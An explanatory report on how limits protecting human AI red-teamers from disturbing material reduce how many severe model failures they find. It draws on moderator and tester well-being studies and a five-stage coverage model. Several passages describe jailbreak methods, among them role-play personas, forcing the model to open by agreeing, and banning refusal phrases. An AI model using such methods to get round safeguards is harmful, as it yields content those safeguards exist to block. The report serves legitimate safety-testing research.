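# How limits on human exposure to disturbing outputs affect what AI red teams find

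## How red teams test AI models and why their exposure is limited

AI red-teaming means testing an AI model by trying, as an adversary would, to make it produce harmful outputs. The aim is to find failures before users encounter them, so the developer can retrain the model or add a filter. The term comes from the United States military, which assigned some of its own forces to play the enemy in war games. The enemy team was called red because the presumed enemy during the Cold War was the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists borrowed the term for staged break-ins, and AI developers borrowed it from them.

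A tester writes the prompts and talks with the model. A reviewer reads or views the outputs and judges whether, and how badly, they break the developer's rules. One person often does both jobs, and either job can expose people to violent, sexual and hateful material for hours at a time. An exposure limit is any tool, rule or law that reduces how much of this material testers and reviewers see or create.

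Exposure limits exist to protect the people doing the work, but people who see less may also find less. Developers have rarely measured how these limits affect coverage, which is the share of a model's severe failures that a red-teaming exercise finds, recognises and reports. A severe failure is an output, or a repeatable way of getting one, that falls in the worst class of the developer's own harm scale.

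### The steps of an exercise

Red teaming has no standard procedure, but most exercises follow a similar cycle. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator, illustrates it with an invented social media company, whose users are mostly children, that plans to add a chatbot that produces text and images.

In Ofcom's hypothetical example, the team first chooses a harm category, eating disorders, and agrees on what counts as a harmful output. Its members, who include a specialist in eating disorders, then write prompts based on personas. One persona is a child who comes across eating disorder content while asking about food or exercise. Another already has an eating disorder and searches with the code words that online communities use. The testers write the first prompts by hand, then use a language model to vary them until they have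 10,000.

Testers then talk to the model. It often refuses plain requests, so they disguise them. They may ask the model to answer in character, tell it to begin by agreeing, or forbid it to use phrases such as "I can't". Some failures appear only after a long exchange. One expert told Ofcom that firms are less likely to fix a weakness that takes more than 20 turns to reach, because ordinary users rarely go that far, although a determined abuser might.

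Someone then has to judge the outputs. Some teams mark each one safe or unsafe. ActiveFence, a safety company, has used a five-point scale that distinguishes refusing a request from failing to understand it, because a model that failed to understand may comply once it becomes more capable. Teams often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of prompts that produced the harm being tested for. A low rate does not show that the tests covered most possible attacks, because it counts only the attacks somebody thought of.

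Finally, the tester records what the model produced and how the prompt got past its safeguards, then starts again. In Ofcom's hypothetical example, the team finds that the chatbot is weakest on images and role-play prompts. The service adds filters for both and delays the launch until they are in place.

### What testers see and hear

*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) lists the harm categories that red-teaming shares with social media moderation, including graphic violence, hate speech, harassment, sexual content, terrorism, human trafficking, self-harm, child abuse and misinformation. Nobody seems to have ranked these by how much they distress testers, but workers' accounts repeatedly mention violence and child abuse. One respondent in *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024), a study of people who moderate content, label data or red-team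 AI models, said they could no longer watch or listen to stories involving child endangerment, gore or mutilation, even outside work.

How dangerous an output is differs from how upsetting it is. Instructions for building a weapon can be a severe failure but dull to read. Hate speech may barely affect one reviewer but wear down another who belongs to the group under attack. Limits meant to reduce distress therefore affect some harm categories more than others, with the greatest effect on graphic and abusive material.

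Reviewers can take in a text reply or a still image quickly, but an audio file may run for several minutes, and a video contains many frames as well as a soundtrack. Ofcom warns that audio and video therefore take longer to review and that people are more likely to miss something. Sound also seems to make disturbing material more distressing. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites moderators who watched videos muted because the media affected them much more with the sound on. People testing a voice model can hardly mute it, since they are testing the sound.

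Fewer people seem to work on the difficult formats. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed people in or close to red-teaming in China. Of the 15 whose formats they counted, 12 worked mainly with text and eight with images, while two tested video and two tested audio.

### How the work differs from content moderation

A content moderator decides whether material that someone else made may stay online, whereas a tester has to create the material. Gillespie and colleagues divide the tester's work into adopting the persona of an adversary such as a harasser, trafficker or terrorist, inventing a plan that this person might use against the system, and evaluating the result. Preparing for this work can also be unpleasant. One tester told Zhang and colleagues about reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people talk on them, then bringing that language back to the team.

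Pendse and colleagues use the term interactional labour for the repeated cycle of simulating a malicious actor, anticipating harms and documenting them. They argue that taking part in something harmful affects people differently from watching it, and they draw on the concept of moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people commit, fail to prevent or witness acts that violate their deeply held beliefs. Zhang and colleagues found a version of this among testers, some of whom felt worse about themselves as they got better at making a model misbehave.

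Pendse and colleagues argue that testers can be harmed even when they know they are talking to a machine. They cite a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a simulated learner whenever she answered wrongly. Participants knew she was not real but still showed physiological signs of stress. The effect was weaker, but still present, when she communicated only by text. The researchers also cite actors who played depressed or dying patients for medical trainees and began to have similar symptoms.

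These parallels make the mechanism plausible but do not establish how common it is, and a stress response during a simulated task is very different from lasting injury. When Zhang and colleagues presented their findings to 14 content workers in workshops, moral injury was among the three challenges that drew the least agreement. However, only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester, so most of the group had little opportunity to experience it.

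### Evidence of psychological harm

Most of the measurements come from content moderators. In *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, Spence and colleagues (2024) surveyed moderators online. Of the 213 who started the survey, 188 completed the CORE-10, a ten-item questionnaire on psychological distress over the past week. Just over half (53.0%) scored above the cut-off that separates clinical from non-clinical samples, 34.6% scored in the moderate-to-severe range, and 6.9% counted as healthy.

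The researchers recruited moderators through professional networks, social media and word of mouth, and distressed moderators may have been more likely to respond. Spence and DeMarco (2025) partly addressed this concern in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* by surveying a single company, where 80% of the moderators responded. Across the two surveys, between a quarter and a third of moderators scored moderate to severe.

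Both surveys also found a dose-response effect, with moderators who saw distressing content every day reporting more distress than those who saw it less often. This is the most direct support for limiting exposure, but it is weaker than it looks. In the 2024 survey, moderators exposed daily scored 3.35 points higher on the CORE-10 than those exposed less than once a month, after adjustment for age, sex, location and time in the job. The gap shrank to 1.07 points and was no longer statistically significant when Spence and colleagues also adjusted for whether moderators talked to colleagues about difficult material, whether they got feedback on how their work helped users, and whether they felt bad about taking breaks. They conclude that support reduces the effect of the content. But workplaces with heavy exposure may also be worse in other ways, and a survey taken at one moment can't separate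 the two explanations.

In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) assessed moderators with both questionnaires and clinical interviews, which gave rather different results. Of 166 moderators working for international contractors, 25.9% scored above the questionnaire cut-off for probable post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and 48.5% above the one for depression. In an American sample of 19 moderators, the questionnaire flagged five for PTSD, but trained interviewers judged that only one currently had it, so questionnaires probably overstate how many moderators have PTSD. The interviewers did find a current mood disorder in three of the 19, compared with none of 26 data labellers and technology support workers, but this difference rests on a handful of people whom nobody had assessed before they took the job.

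The number of hours moderators spent on distressing content each day did not reliably predict symptoms in either of these samples. Gauthier and colleagues suspect that this is because employers already cap exposure. Most of the moderators saw about four hours or less a day, so their hours may have varied too little for an effect to show up. If that explanation is right, the result is not evidence against caps.

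There is little evidence about the testers themselves. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 67 content workers and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023, but only nine of the survey respondents and seven of the interviewees did any red-teaming. Across all survey respondents, those with more weekly exposure and longer unbroken stretches of it slept worse. Nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare on average, at 2.56 on a seven-point frequency scale. The red-teamers had a median of 15 hours of exposure a week, while most of the full group spent 30 to 40 hours reviewing or generating content. Red-teaming had barely become a full-time job then, so these figures may understate what a full-time tester now experiences.

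*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) took measurements before and after red-teaming sessions. The participants were 20 people from regional universities in South Korea, a group that employers and others often look down on. They tried to make language models produce stereotypes about people like themselves. The sessions, which lasted two to two and a half hours, left participants with stress and negative reflections on their group's identity, but also with a stronger sense of agency from protecting others. The researchers excluded applicants who reported symptoms such as hypervigilance or disturbed sleep, so more vulnerable people might react worse. A single session also reveals little about the effects of months of such work.

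Evan Selinger and Brenda Leong, who had red-teamed AI systems, gave a first-person account in the *Boston Globe* in January 2024. They described a deep emotional toll and an image of a dead face that they expected to remember for far too long. Gillespie and colleagues quote a line from the article as a kind of motto for the trade: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." Accounts like this show what can happen to a tester, but not how often it happens.

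The moderator evidence about viewing disturbing material probably applies to testers too, since the categories are much the same. But testers have tended to spend fewer hours on the material and know that a machine generated it, which suggests less harm. They also helped to make it, which suggests more. Even for moderators, *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found only a few very recent studies and little consensus on what they should measure.

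### The exposure limits and the case for each side

Developers, and in one case legislators, limit exposure in these ways:

| Exposure limit | How it works | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and opt-outs | People learn what a task contains and may decline it or pick another topic | Keep people away from material they would handle badly |
| Legal bans | The law makes it a crime to create or possess certain material, such as child sexual abuse images | Stop anyone, red teams included, from producing or circulating it |
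| Automated attackers | Software writes the prompts | Spare testers from inventing harmful requests |
| Automated screening | Software labels outputs and decides which of them a person sees, and in what order | Reduce the number of harmful outputs people view |
| Display filters | The screen shows an output blurred, in greyscale, smaller or muted | Weaken the impact of what people do view |
| Time limits and rotation | Managers cap hours and move people between tasks | Keep the total dose down and allow recovery |

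Counselling, peer support and debriefing help people cope with exposure without reducing it, so they are not exposure limits in this sense.

Different limits address different kinds of harm. Blurring an image may make it less disturbing to look at, but it doesn't relieve a tester's guilt at having asked for it. Using prompts written by someone else might. One tester told Zhang and colleagues that working from a prepared list was reassuring because "I didn't come up with this". Automating the attacks takes that idea further, but someone may still have to read the results. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) used simulations with no human participants, yet the research still involved reading narratives of murder, abuse and self-harm. The paper warns that people who review automated red-teaming face exposure similar to that of people who do the work by hand.

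The case for limits starts from the employer's duty to provide a safe workplace. Pendse and colleagues trace this duty to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which calls for just and favourable conditions of work, and to reforms that made employers responsible for identifying and reducing hazards after disasters such as the 1911 Triangle Shirtwaist Factory fire in New York. Laboratories issue chemical-resistant suits, and Pendse and colleagues argue that red teams need equally serious protection against psychological injury. The American psychiatric diagnostic manual already recognises that repeated work-related exposure to traumatic material through electronic media can cause PTSD. Technology companies have paid tens of millions of dollars in settlements to content moderators diagnosed with it.

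Testers often have limited means of protecting themselves. Gillespie and colleagues point out that employees may not be free to refuse a red-teaming request, that confidentiality agreements discourage complaints, and that contractors and volunteers get only the support organisers choose to offer. They also distrust the claim that an event was safe because nobody used the on-call therapists, since people who need help may not seek it.

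A failure that red teams miss reaches users who never agreed to see it and have no counsellor on call. Ofcom gives the example of a child with an eating disorder. Other failures hurt people who never use the model, such as someone whose face appears in a fabricated sexual image. Ofcom accepts that no red team will discover every vulnerability, partly because abusers may spend hours on an attack that testers lack the resources to reproduce. Any limit that reduces the time testers spend on an attack, or obscures its result, could cause them to miss more vulnerabilities.

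Lifting the limits would not necessarily close the gap in coverage. One content worker told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful material can cloud a person's judgement, and the job consists largely of judging. Pendse and colleagues add that persistent, uncontrollable stress can reduce the creativity testers need to find new attacks. If they are right, some protections would raise coverage, but they raise this as a question for future research and have not tested it.

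## Five stages at which a severe failure can be missed

A red team reports a severe failure only if five things happen. First, someone tests the AI model on the topic. Second, the model produces the harmful output in response. Third, the output reaches a person, or a grader (a classifier or language model that judges whether an output is harmful) that the team has reason to trust. Fourth, that person or grader recognises the harm. Fifth, the person or grader rates its severity correctly. If any step fails, the final report reads as it would if the failure did not exist.

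This gives a simple way to calculate coverage. Each step has a conditional probability, which is the share of severe failures that pass it out of those that passed every earlier step. Coverage is the product of the five:

coverage = P(attempted) × P(elicited | attempted) × P(delivered | elicited) × P(recognised | delivered) × P(graded correctly | recognised)

The vertical bar means "given that". The formula holds even if the steps influence one another, because each probability is conditional on the earlier steps. The result can be wrong if one of the probabilities comes from a different setting, such as a recognition rate from a study of ordinary photographs applied to the severe outputs that reach a red team's reviewers.

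### What each probability covers

The attempt probability is the share of severe failures that somebody tries to provoke. Opt-outs, screening of testers and legal bans affect it directly, and time limits affect it indirectly by leaving fewer hours for unusual ideas. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes an exercise at the AI developer Anthropic in which 324 crowdworkers chose topics within their own risk tolerance. Reviewers later tagged about 1,000 of the 38,961 attacks by topic. Discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common tags, while child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common.

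One would expect that pattern if people avoided the most upsetting topics, but there was no comparison group with assigned topics. The same crowd also made no attacks on the models' ability to write computer code, a subject that is not distressing but that the instructions had not suggested.

Elicitation is the chance that an attempt produces the severe output before the tester gives up. It depends on skill, persistence, luck and the kind of harm being tested. Time limits and rotation can cut an attack short, and automated attackers replace a person's skill with a program's. In the simulations for *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, which covered three kinds of harm and five target models, changing the kind of harm shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, and changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. A team that moves testers from one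 harm category to another therefore can't assume they will find as many failures in the same hours.

Delivery is the chance that the output then reaches a person or a trusted grader. Automated screening and any option to skip affect this chance. Ganguli and colleagues' reviewers saw a preview of each harmful conversation and could move on without opening it, which protects the reviewer but leaves the conversation unrated unless someone else takes it. Graders can also receive an incomplete output. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight graders. One of them, the HarmBench classifier, received only the first 1,500 characters of each reply, so any harm after that point would not have reached it.

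Recognition is the chance that whoever receives the output sees that it is harmful. Display filters can lower it by removing detail. One content worker told Zhang and colleagues that they viewed images unfiltered to understand the context, while another needed the black-and-white filter to do the job at all. Recognition is far from perfect even without limits on exposure. Wan and colleagues gave their eight graders the same 1,040 outputs, and the graders agreed easily about refusals but disagreed about most of the successful attacks. All eight agreed on 928 outputs, and the remaining 112 included 39 of the 48 that a human annotator had labelled as successful attacks.

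Grading is the chance that a reviewer who recognises the harm also puts it in the right severity class. A severe failure marked as moderate may wait behind less urgent work or be left out of the summary. Display filters can also affect grading, because a video shown small and without sound may still look violent, but less so. The choice of cutoff can matter too. When Wan and colleagues had a language model score outputs for harm from 1 to 5, the attack success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or more counted as successes, and 1.3% if only the top score did.

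People also disagree about how successful an attack was. Ganguli and colleagues had several people rate each attack and measured their agreement with Fleiss's kappa, on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 when they reduced the ratings to success or failure. Part of that gap arises because more categories give people more ways to differ, but neither figure is high.

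### A worked example

The numbers below are made up for illustration, and real values would differ between harm categories, formats and teams. The table tracks 100 severe failures through the five stages, first without exposure limits and then with them.

| Step | Probability without limits | Failures remaining | Probability with limits | Failures remaining | Relative fall in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
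| Attempt | 0.90 | 90 | 0.75 | 75 | 17% |
| Elicitation | 0.70 | 63 | 0.60 | 45 | 14% |
| Delivery | 0.90 | 57 | 0.80 | 36 | 11% |
| Recognition | 0.95 | 54 | 0.835 | 30 | 12% |
| Grading | 0.95 | 51 | 0.90 | 27 | 5% |

Coverage drops from about 51% to about 27%, although no single probability falls by more than 17%. If a different person managed each step, each would see a modest loss and might reasonably accept it to protect staff. Nobody would see the combined loss unless someone multiplied the five probabilities together.

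Repairing only one step doesn't help much either. Restoring only recognition, to 0.95, would raise coverage from 27% to about 31%, and restoring only attempts, to 0.90, would raise it to about 32%. Even without limits, the red team misses 49 of the 100 failures, mostly at elicitation, which is the weakest step in this example with or without limits.

### Why average accuracy can hide the loss

Sensitivity is a better measure than accuracy of how a new limit affects the detection of severe failures. It is the share of truly harmful items that a person or a grader flags, calculated here for severe failures alone. Accuracy is the share of all the reviewers' judgements that are correct. Severe failures are rare, so missing them barely lowers accuracy. Limits are also often strictest on the worst material, so the errors they cause fall mostly on the few items that matter most.

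Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are severe, and a display filter blurs only the most graphic ones. Their judgements on the other 990 stay exactly as they were. These numbers are again illustrative:

| | Severe items caught, of 10 | Other items judged correctly, of 990 | Accuracy on all 1,000 | Sensitivity to severe items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 9 | 941 | 95.0% | 90% |
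| With the filter | 5 | 941 | 94.6% | 50% |
| Missing every severe item | 0 | 941 | 94.1% | 0% |

With the filter, reviewers miss four of the nine severe items they used to catch, and accuracy falls by 0.4 percentage points, which most teams would attribute to noise. If the filter also prevented four false alarms among the other 990 items, accuracy would not change.

Wan and colleagues' data provide a real example of the same arithmetic, though it concerns graders rather than exposure limits, and successful attacks rather than severe failures. Judged against human labels, the HarmBench classifier missed 21 of the 48 successes and raised 6 false alarms. Another grader, Llama Guard 3, missed 3 and raised 20. Their accuracy was almost identical, at 97.4% and 97.8%, but their sensitivity was 56% and 94%. A third program, built to detect toxic language, caught none of the 48 and was still right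 about 95% of the time. It failed because most of the successful attacks produced harmful instructions in polite wording. The labels came from a single annotator, so a second might change the exact figures but probably wouldn't eliminate such a wide gap in sensitivity.

The misses also clustered by type of request. On one of the two AI models tested, 14 of the 16 successes that the HarmBench classifier missed were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. Exposure limits could cause a similar cluster of misses in graphic material. In the worked example, the recognition probability of 0.835 with limits could be the average of 0.95 for dry text such as weapon instructions, where blurring changes nothing, and 0.72 for an equal number of graphic images. Even an average over severe failures alone can therefore hide a weak category. Estimating these probabilities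 properly requires methods such as seeded items, which are known harmful outputs placed in a review queue to test whether reviewers catch them.

### How protection can raise coverage

The limits discussed so far each lower a probability, but some limits could raise one. When testers burn out and leave, a red team loses their skill, and people who expect to find the work unbearable never join. If limits on exposure keep current testers from leaving and attract people who would otherwise stay away, the team makes more attempts, and probably better ones.

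A red-teaming exercise could suffer greatly if distress drove out even a few of its best testers. In Ganguli and colleagues' exercise, about 50 of roughly 300 workers produced around 80% of the attacks, and some workers were much better than others at getting harmful replies. The busiest workers were not always the most useful, since some padded their totals by reusing one template with different words. Workers received warnings, could choose their topics, and generally enjoyed the task. This is consistent with the case for protection but doesn't establish it, because there was no unprotected group for comparison.

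*Locating Risk* (2025) reports the views of 23 people who design crowdsourced tasks involving sensitive content, nine of whom had run tasks that asked workers to write adversarial prompts. Two said that extensive screening or disclosure could shrink the pool of workers, and one avoided screening tools so as not to exclude marginalised people. Others thought that honest warnings earned them a good reputation and more attentive workers. One had noticed more short, vague answers when workers had not been adequately warned. These are impressions, and short answers can have other causes, but warnings could plausibly improve the work in this way.

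In the five-stage model, if a display filter lowers recognition from 0.95 to 0.835 and causes no other losses, the product of the attempt and elicitation probabilities must rise by about 14% to keep coverage the same. Raising attempts from 0.90 to 0.95 and elicitation from 0.70 to 0.76 would be just enough to keep coverage at about 51%. That seems achievable if the filter keeps skilled testers in the job. It seems much less likely that the whole package of limits in the worked example could be offset this way, because the losses at delivery, recognition and grading alone would require the same product to rise from 0.63 to about 0.85.

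The argument is strongest for protections that hide nothing from the reviewer. A clear warning or a free choice of topic doesn't make a severe failure harder to recognize, although free choice may leave some topics untested.

### What the model leaves out

The five-stage model treats elicitation as a single event, but testers can try again, and AI models give different replies to the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 plainly worded harmful requests to five AI models. With one reply per request, generated by choosing the most probable word at each step, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random replies per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them.

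That came to more than three million replies for each AI model, far too many for people to read, so a grader judged them. Some of the increase could be false alarms. A grader that wrongly flagged one reply in 10,000 would, through these errors alone, flag at least one reply for about 63% of the requests. But Olmo-3-7B reached only 17.9% under the same grader, so false alarms probably do not explain most of the increase for Llama.

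*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines elicitation probability as the chance that a single reply to a given query shows the unwanted behaviour, and reports that for many queries it is above zero but below 1%. If that chance is p, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in n independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, 20 tries give an 18% chance and 10 tries give 10%. With p at 30%, 20 tries make it almost certain and 10 tries give 97%. A time limit that halved the number of tries would therefore barely affect the discovery of common failures but would nearly halve the discovery of rare ones. If people read the results, extra tries also increase how much they have to read. Ganguli and colleagues showed their workers two replies at every turn, which doubled both the opportunities to catch a harmful one and the amount of reading.

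A second omission is that a red team may find the same failure by more than one route. Anthropic staff who tested informally alongside the crowdworkers found that they could get harmful replies by asking a model to play a malevolent character. The crowdworkers' data contained no attacks of this type. If two efforts each found 27% of severe failures and their misses were unrelated, together they would find about 47%. In practice their misses would often overlap, because a legal ban would apply to both efforts and a shared grader would miss the same kinds of failure in both.

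The stages also feed back into one another. Testers improve an attack by looking at what it produced, so a filter or screen that hides a nearly successful reply could lower elicitation on the next try as well as recognition on this one. The five-stage model runs in one direction and doesn't include this feedback, so it may understate how much hiding outputs from the people who write the prompts reduces the chance of finding a failure.

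Finally, the model counts every severe failure equally, whether it would reach ten users or ten million. It also ends at the report, so it does not cover whether anyone fixes what the red team found. Gillespie and colleagues note that it is unclear how many of the problems red teams identify have led to a fix.

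## Topics that testers decline or are screened out of

A red team can lose coverage before anyone writes a prompt. Some people read the content warning and never sign up. Others join but avoid the subjects they find hardest, and organisers may turn away applicants who seem likely to suffer. All of this makes it less likely that anyone will test for failures on these subjects, and careful review can't reveal failures that nobody tested for.

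Some limits leave gaps in coverage that are harder for organisers to notice than others. If a tester refuses a topic they were offered, organisers know that someone else needs to cover it. If organisers only advise testers to stay within their own risk tolerance, a tester picks another subject and nobody learns which one they avoided. Gaps caused by screening are the hardest to notice, because organisers never see what rejected applicants would have found.

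Advice about risk tolerance also assumes that people know their own. Pendse and colleagues suggest borrowing a method from journalists who handle traumatic footage. Before they start, these journalists ask people who have worked with similar material what it was like. They also write down how stress usually affects their behaviour, emotions, beliefs about their work and physical health, then cut back when they notice those signs. Preparing this way would give testers a better basis for consent than a short warning does, though nobody seems to have measured this in a red team.

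### Anthropic's 2022 safeguards

Ganguli and colleagues interviewed people who had worked on worker safety at large technology companies before designing their exercise. Their instructions told testers why they wanted the data and what kinds of upsetting content might come up. Testers could choose their topics, and the researchers encouraged them to take breaks, limit their hours and alternate with milder tasks. The researchers thought reviewing the transcripts might be riskier than writing the attacks, so they gave that job to a smaller group. They had closer contact with these reviewers and set up a chat channel where the reviewers could talk to them and to one another.

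The professionals also advised paying people for their time instead of setting quotas, which add stress. The researchers paid reviewers this way, at a rate of at least $20 an hour. But 307 of the 324 testers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. Paying by the conversation rewards speed, which helps explain why some testers recycled templates. It may also have affected which topics testers chose, because it gave them little reason to spend an hour on an upsetting, difficult subject.

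Reviewers who answered the well-being survey reported little distress on average. They rated ten feelings from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("very"). The average was 0.31 for upset and 0.24 for each of ashamed, nervous and afraid, while attentive scored highest at 1.73. Some reviewers wrote that the tasks were fun. But these averages come from only 49 responses from a pool of 15 people. The survey was optional, and reviewers who disliked the work may have skipped it or left. The researchers published no equivalent ratings for the testers. All of the material was text, so the results are little evidence of how people would cope with images or video.

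### Did free choice leave topics thin?

Child abuse, self-harm and terrorism may have come up less often in the Anthropic sample for reasons other than testers choosing to avoid them. The instructions asked testers to make the assistant say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", which suggests insults and hate speech, and listed a few example topics. Testers described their plan before each attack, but only for attacks they went ahead with, so the plans don't show which attacks they decided against. A small group also made most of the attacks, so the mix of topics largely reflects their habits.

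A small share of the attacks may also be enough to test a topic. One percent of the full dataset, for example, would be about 390 attacks. Whether that is enough depends on how hard the failures are to provoke and how good the attacks were.

A better test would compare testers who choose their topics with testers who are assigned them. The closest available study is *STAR*, from Google DeepMind (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), which used software to generate different instructions for each conversation. The instructions specified which rule the tester should try to make the chatbot break, how aggressive to be and what kind of user to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, they also specified a demographic group to target. Testers still chose the subject of the conversation. They could opt out, and the researchers paid them for time spent so they had no reason to rush. In January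 2024, 225 testers produced 8,360 conversations.

Weidinger and colleagues then took up to 4,000 conversations from each of several datasets, including Anthropic's and their own DeepMind data, and sorted them into 20 clusters by meaning. The three largest clusters in the Anthropic data held 52% of the conversations and covered requests for help with malicious acts; creative writing and sexually explicit material; and crime. The three largest in the DeepMind data held 56% and covered gender bias, racism and medical topics, which were largely what the instructions were meant to elicit.

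Assigning topics changed which topics the testers covered but did not widen the range. The DeepMind data contained one conversation about mathematics and none in a cluster on software and image analysis. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions do not give broader coverage than structured ones, which seems right, but by the same measure structured instructions did not give broader coverage either. The datasets also involved different AI models, testers and dates, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of letting testers choose. It does suggest that organisers can direct testers to a neglected topic once they have identified it.

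Neither team published how often people used the opt-outs. Opt-out rates for each topic would be better evidence of avoidance than any count of completed attacks.

### Testers who attack stereotypes about themselves

In some exercises, the people with the most relevant knowledge are also the targets of the harm. Participants in the South Korean study by Kim and colleagues, for example, came from universities outside the Seoul area. People disparage these universities as *jibangdae*, and the prejudice extends to dating and marriage.

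The researchers advertised on two online forums, warning that the study might include offensive content about applicants' education, and 117 people responded. They asked applicants to describe times when the stereotype had upset them, to confirm relevant experience, and to complete a trauma questionnaire. They excluded the seven who reported any symptom of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep, and gave them information about counselling. The researchers then chose 20 of the remaining 110. The screening therefore favoured people the stereotype had hurt but removed those with signs of lasting trauma.

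Before the session, the researchers explained the risks again and told participants they could stop at any time and still receive full pay. Staff trained in counselling psychology watched for distress. Each participant then spent 45 minutes trying to make a commercial chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce stereotypes about *jibangdae* graduates. One person stopped ten minutes early. The group made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful. Their most common method was to have the chatbot play a prejudiced character, such as a job interviewer.

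Participants completed psychological questionnaires before and after the task:

| Measure | Change after the task | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Distress, self-rated from 0 to 100 | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative feelings | Rose | 1.00 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 |
| Esteem for their own group | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | – |
| Positive feelings | No significant change | – |

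Cohen's d here is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. A value of 1.08 is large. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 86% of people would finish more distressed than they started.

Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's insults instead of contesting them. Others felt hurt, ashamed or worried about their future. Several participants, including one who said "It feels like the whole world is speaking to me," took the output as society's real opinion of them because the model had learned from what large numbers of people had written.

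The study had no control group, so it's unclear how much of this distress came from participants seeing their own group attacked. Spending forty-five minutes on a demanding task, or reading hateful text about other groups, might also have raised distress. Nobody followed the participants over time, so the effects may have faded within hours or lasted much longer.

Besides a sense of agency, some participants felt proud of a successful attack even when the result hurt them, and many welcomed a rare chance to talk openly about discrimination. Fourteen of the 20 said the session was too short, and most were willing to take part again. All of them had volunteered, and they gave these answers to the researchers straight after the task, which may have made the answers more favourable. Still, an organiser who bars people from testing harms against their own group would deny them these benefits and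 deprive the red team of their knowledge.

### Are the best testers the ones who get hurt?

Kim and colleagues found that participants with higher "bias detection sensitivity" made more successful attacks (r = .488). This sensitivity is a trait of the tester, not a measure of how many harmful outputs a reviewer catches. Participants judged their own attacks, so some of the correlation may arise because people who notice bias more readily probably label more replies as biased, even if their prompts are no better. The estimate is also very imprecise because there were only 20 participants, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.77.

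The correlation is between sensitivity and success, not distress, so it can't establish that the most capable testers suffered most. Emotional effects correlated with other factors. Participants who found the task more frustrating had a larger rise in negative feelings (r = .536), while those more satisfied with their university had a smaller rise in distress (r = −.452).

The interviews give better reasons to take the possibility seriously. Participants drew on painful memories to write their attacks. One, a private tutor, had heard that parents in some neighbourhoods wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, and asked the chatbot to play such a parent gossiping about a *jibangdae* applicant. Others asked follow-up questions when a reply made them uncomfortable because it felt like discrimination they had experienced. If insiders find subtle harms this way, some of the hurt is part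 of the method. One participant whose attacks all failed still felt ashamed of having used personal experience to push the chatbot towards calling *jibangdae* students inferior.

Weidinger and colleagues used a larger sample and separated the task of provoking a harm from that of recognising it. Reviewers who belonged to the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for reviewers from outside it. For stereotypes, the rates were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. Insiders more often objected to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes, while outsiders were more likely to excuse a reply because it carried a disclaimer. There is no independent standard for checking these judgements, so some of the extra flags may be false alarms, but outsiders could be expected to miss indirect slurs.

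Insiders had no clear advantage in attacking. They got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations, compared with 29% for outsiders, and the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that outsiders could write the attacks and insiders could judge the results, which would reduce the burden on the targeted group. The insiders would still have to read hateful material about themselves, but they wouldn't have to invent it or draw on their own memories.

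That division of labour may not suit every harm. The DeepMind testers targeted groups defined by race and gender in the United States, where most people already know the common stereotypes. Outsiders probably know much less about prejudices like that against *jibangdae* graduates, so they would have fewer ideas about where to start.

Opt-outs can therefore reduce how often reviewers recognize harmful outputs, as well as how often testers try to elicit them. If everyone in a targeted group declines to review hate speech about that group, others can still review the conversations, but based on the DeepMind figures, the team would flag almost a fifth fewer of them.

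### Who can refuse, and who does the work instead

A right to refuse does little for testers who fear losing their jobs, and work that one tester refuses may be given to another. Ren and colleagues heard an example from a woman who tested AI for a technology company. At first, mostly men tested for AI-generated pornography. When some said it made them uncomfortable, managers moved them to other work or they left. Managers regarded women as more "stable" and less likely to quit, and gradually gave all of this testing to women. The change may not have reduced coverage of the topic at all, but it shifted the exposure from men to women.

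This is one person's account, and only two of the 17 people interviewed were women, so it can't show how common the practice is. But other interviewees also described red teams whose members had little power. One team consisted of four part-time interns. On a government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers defending the system. People in that position may find it hard to decline anything. Gillespie and colleagues warn that companies may also rely unfairly on minority employees for perspectives a team lacks.

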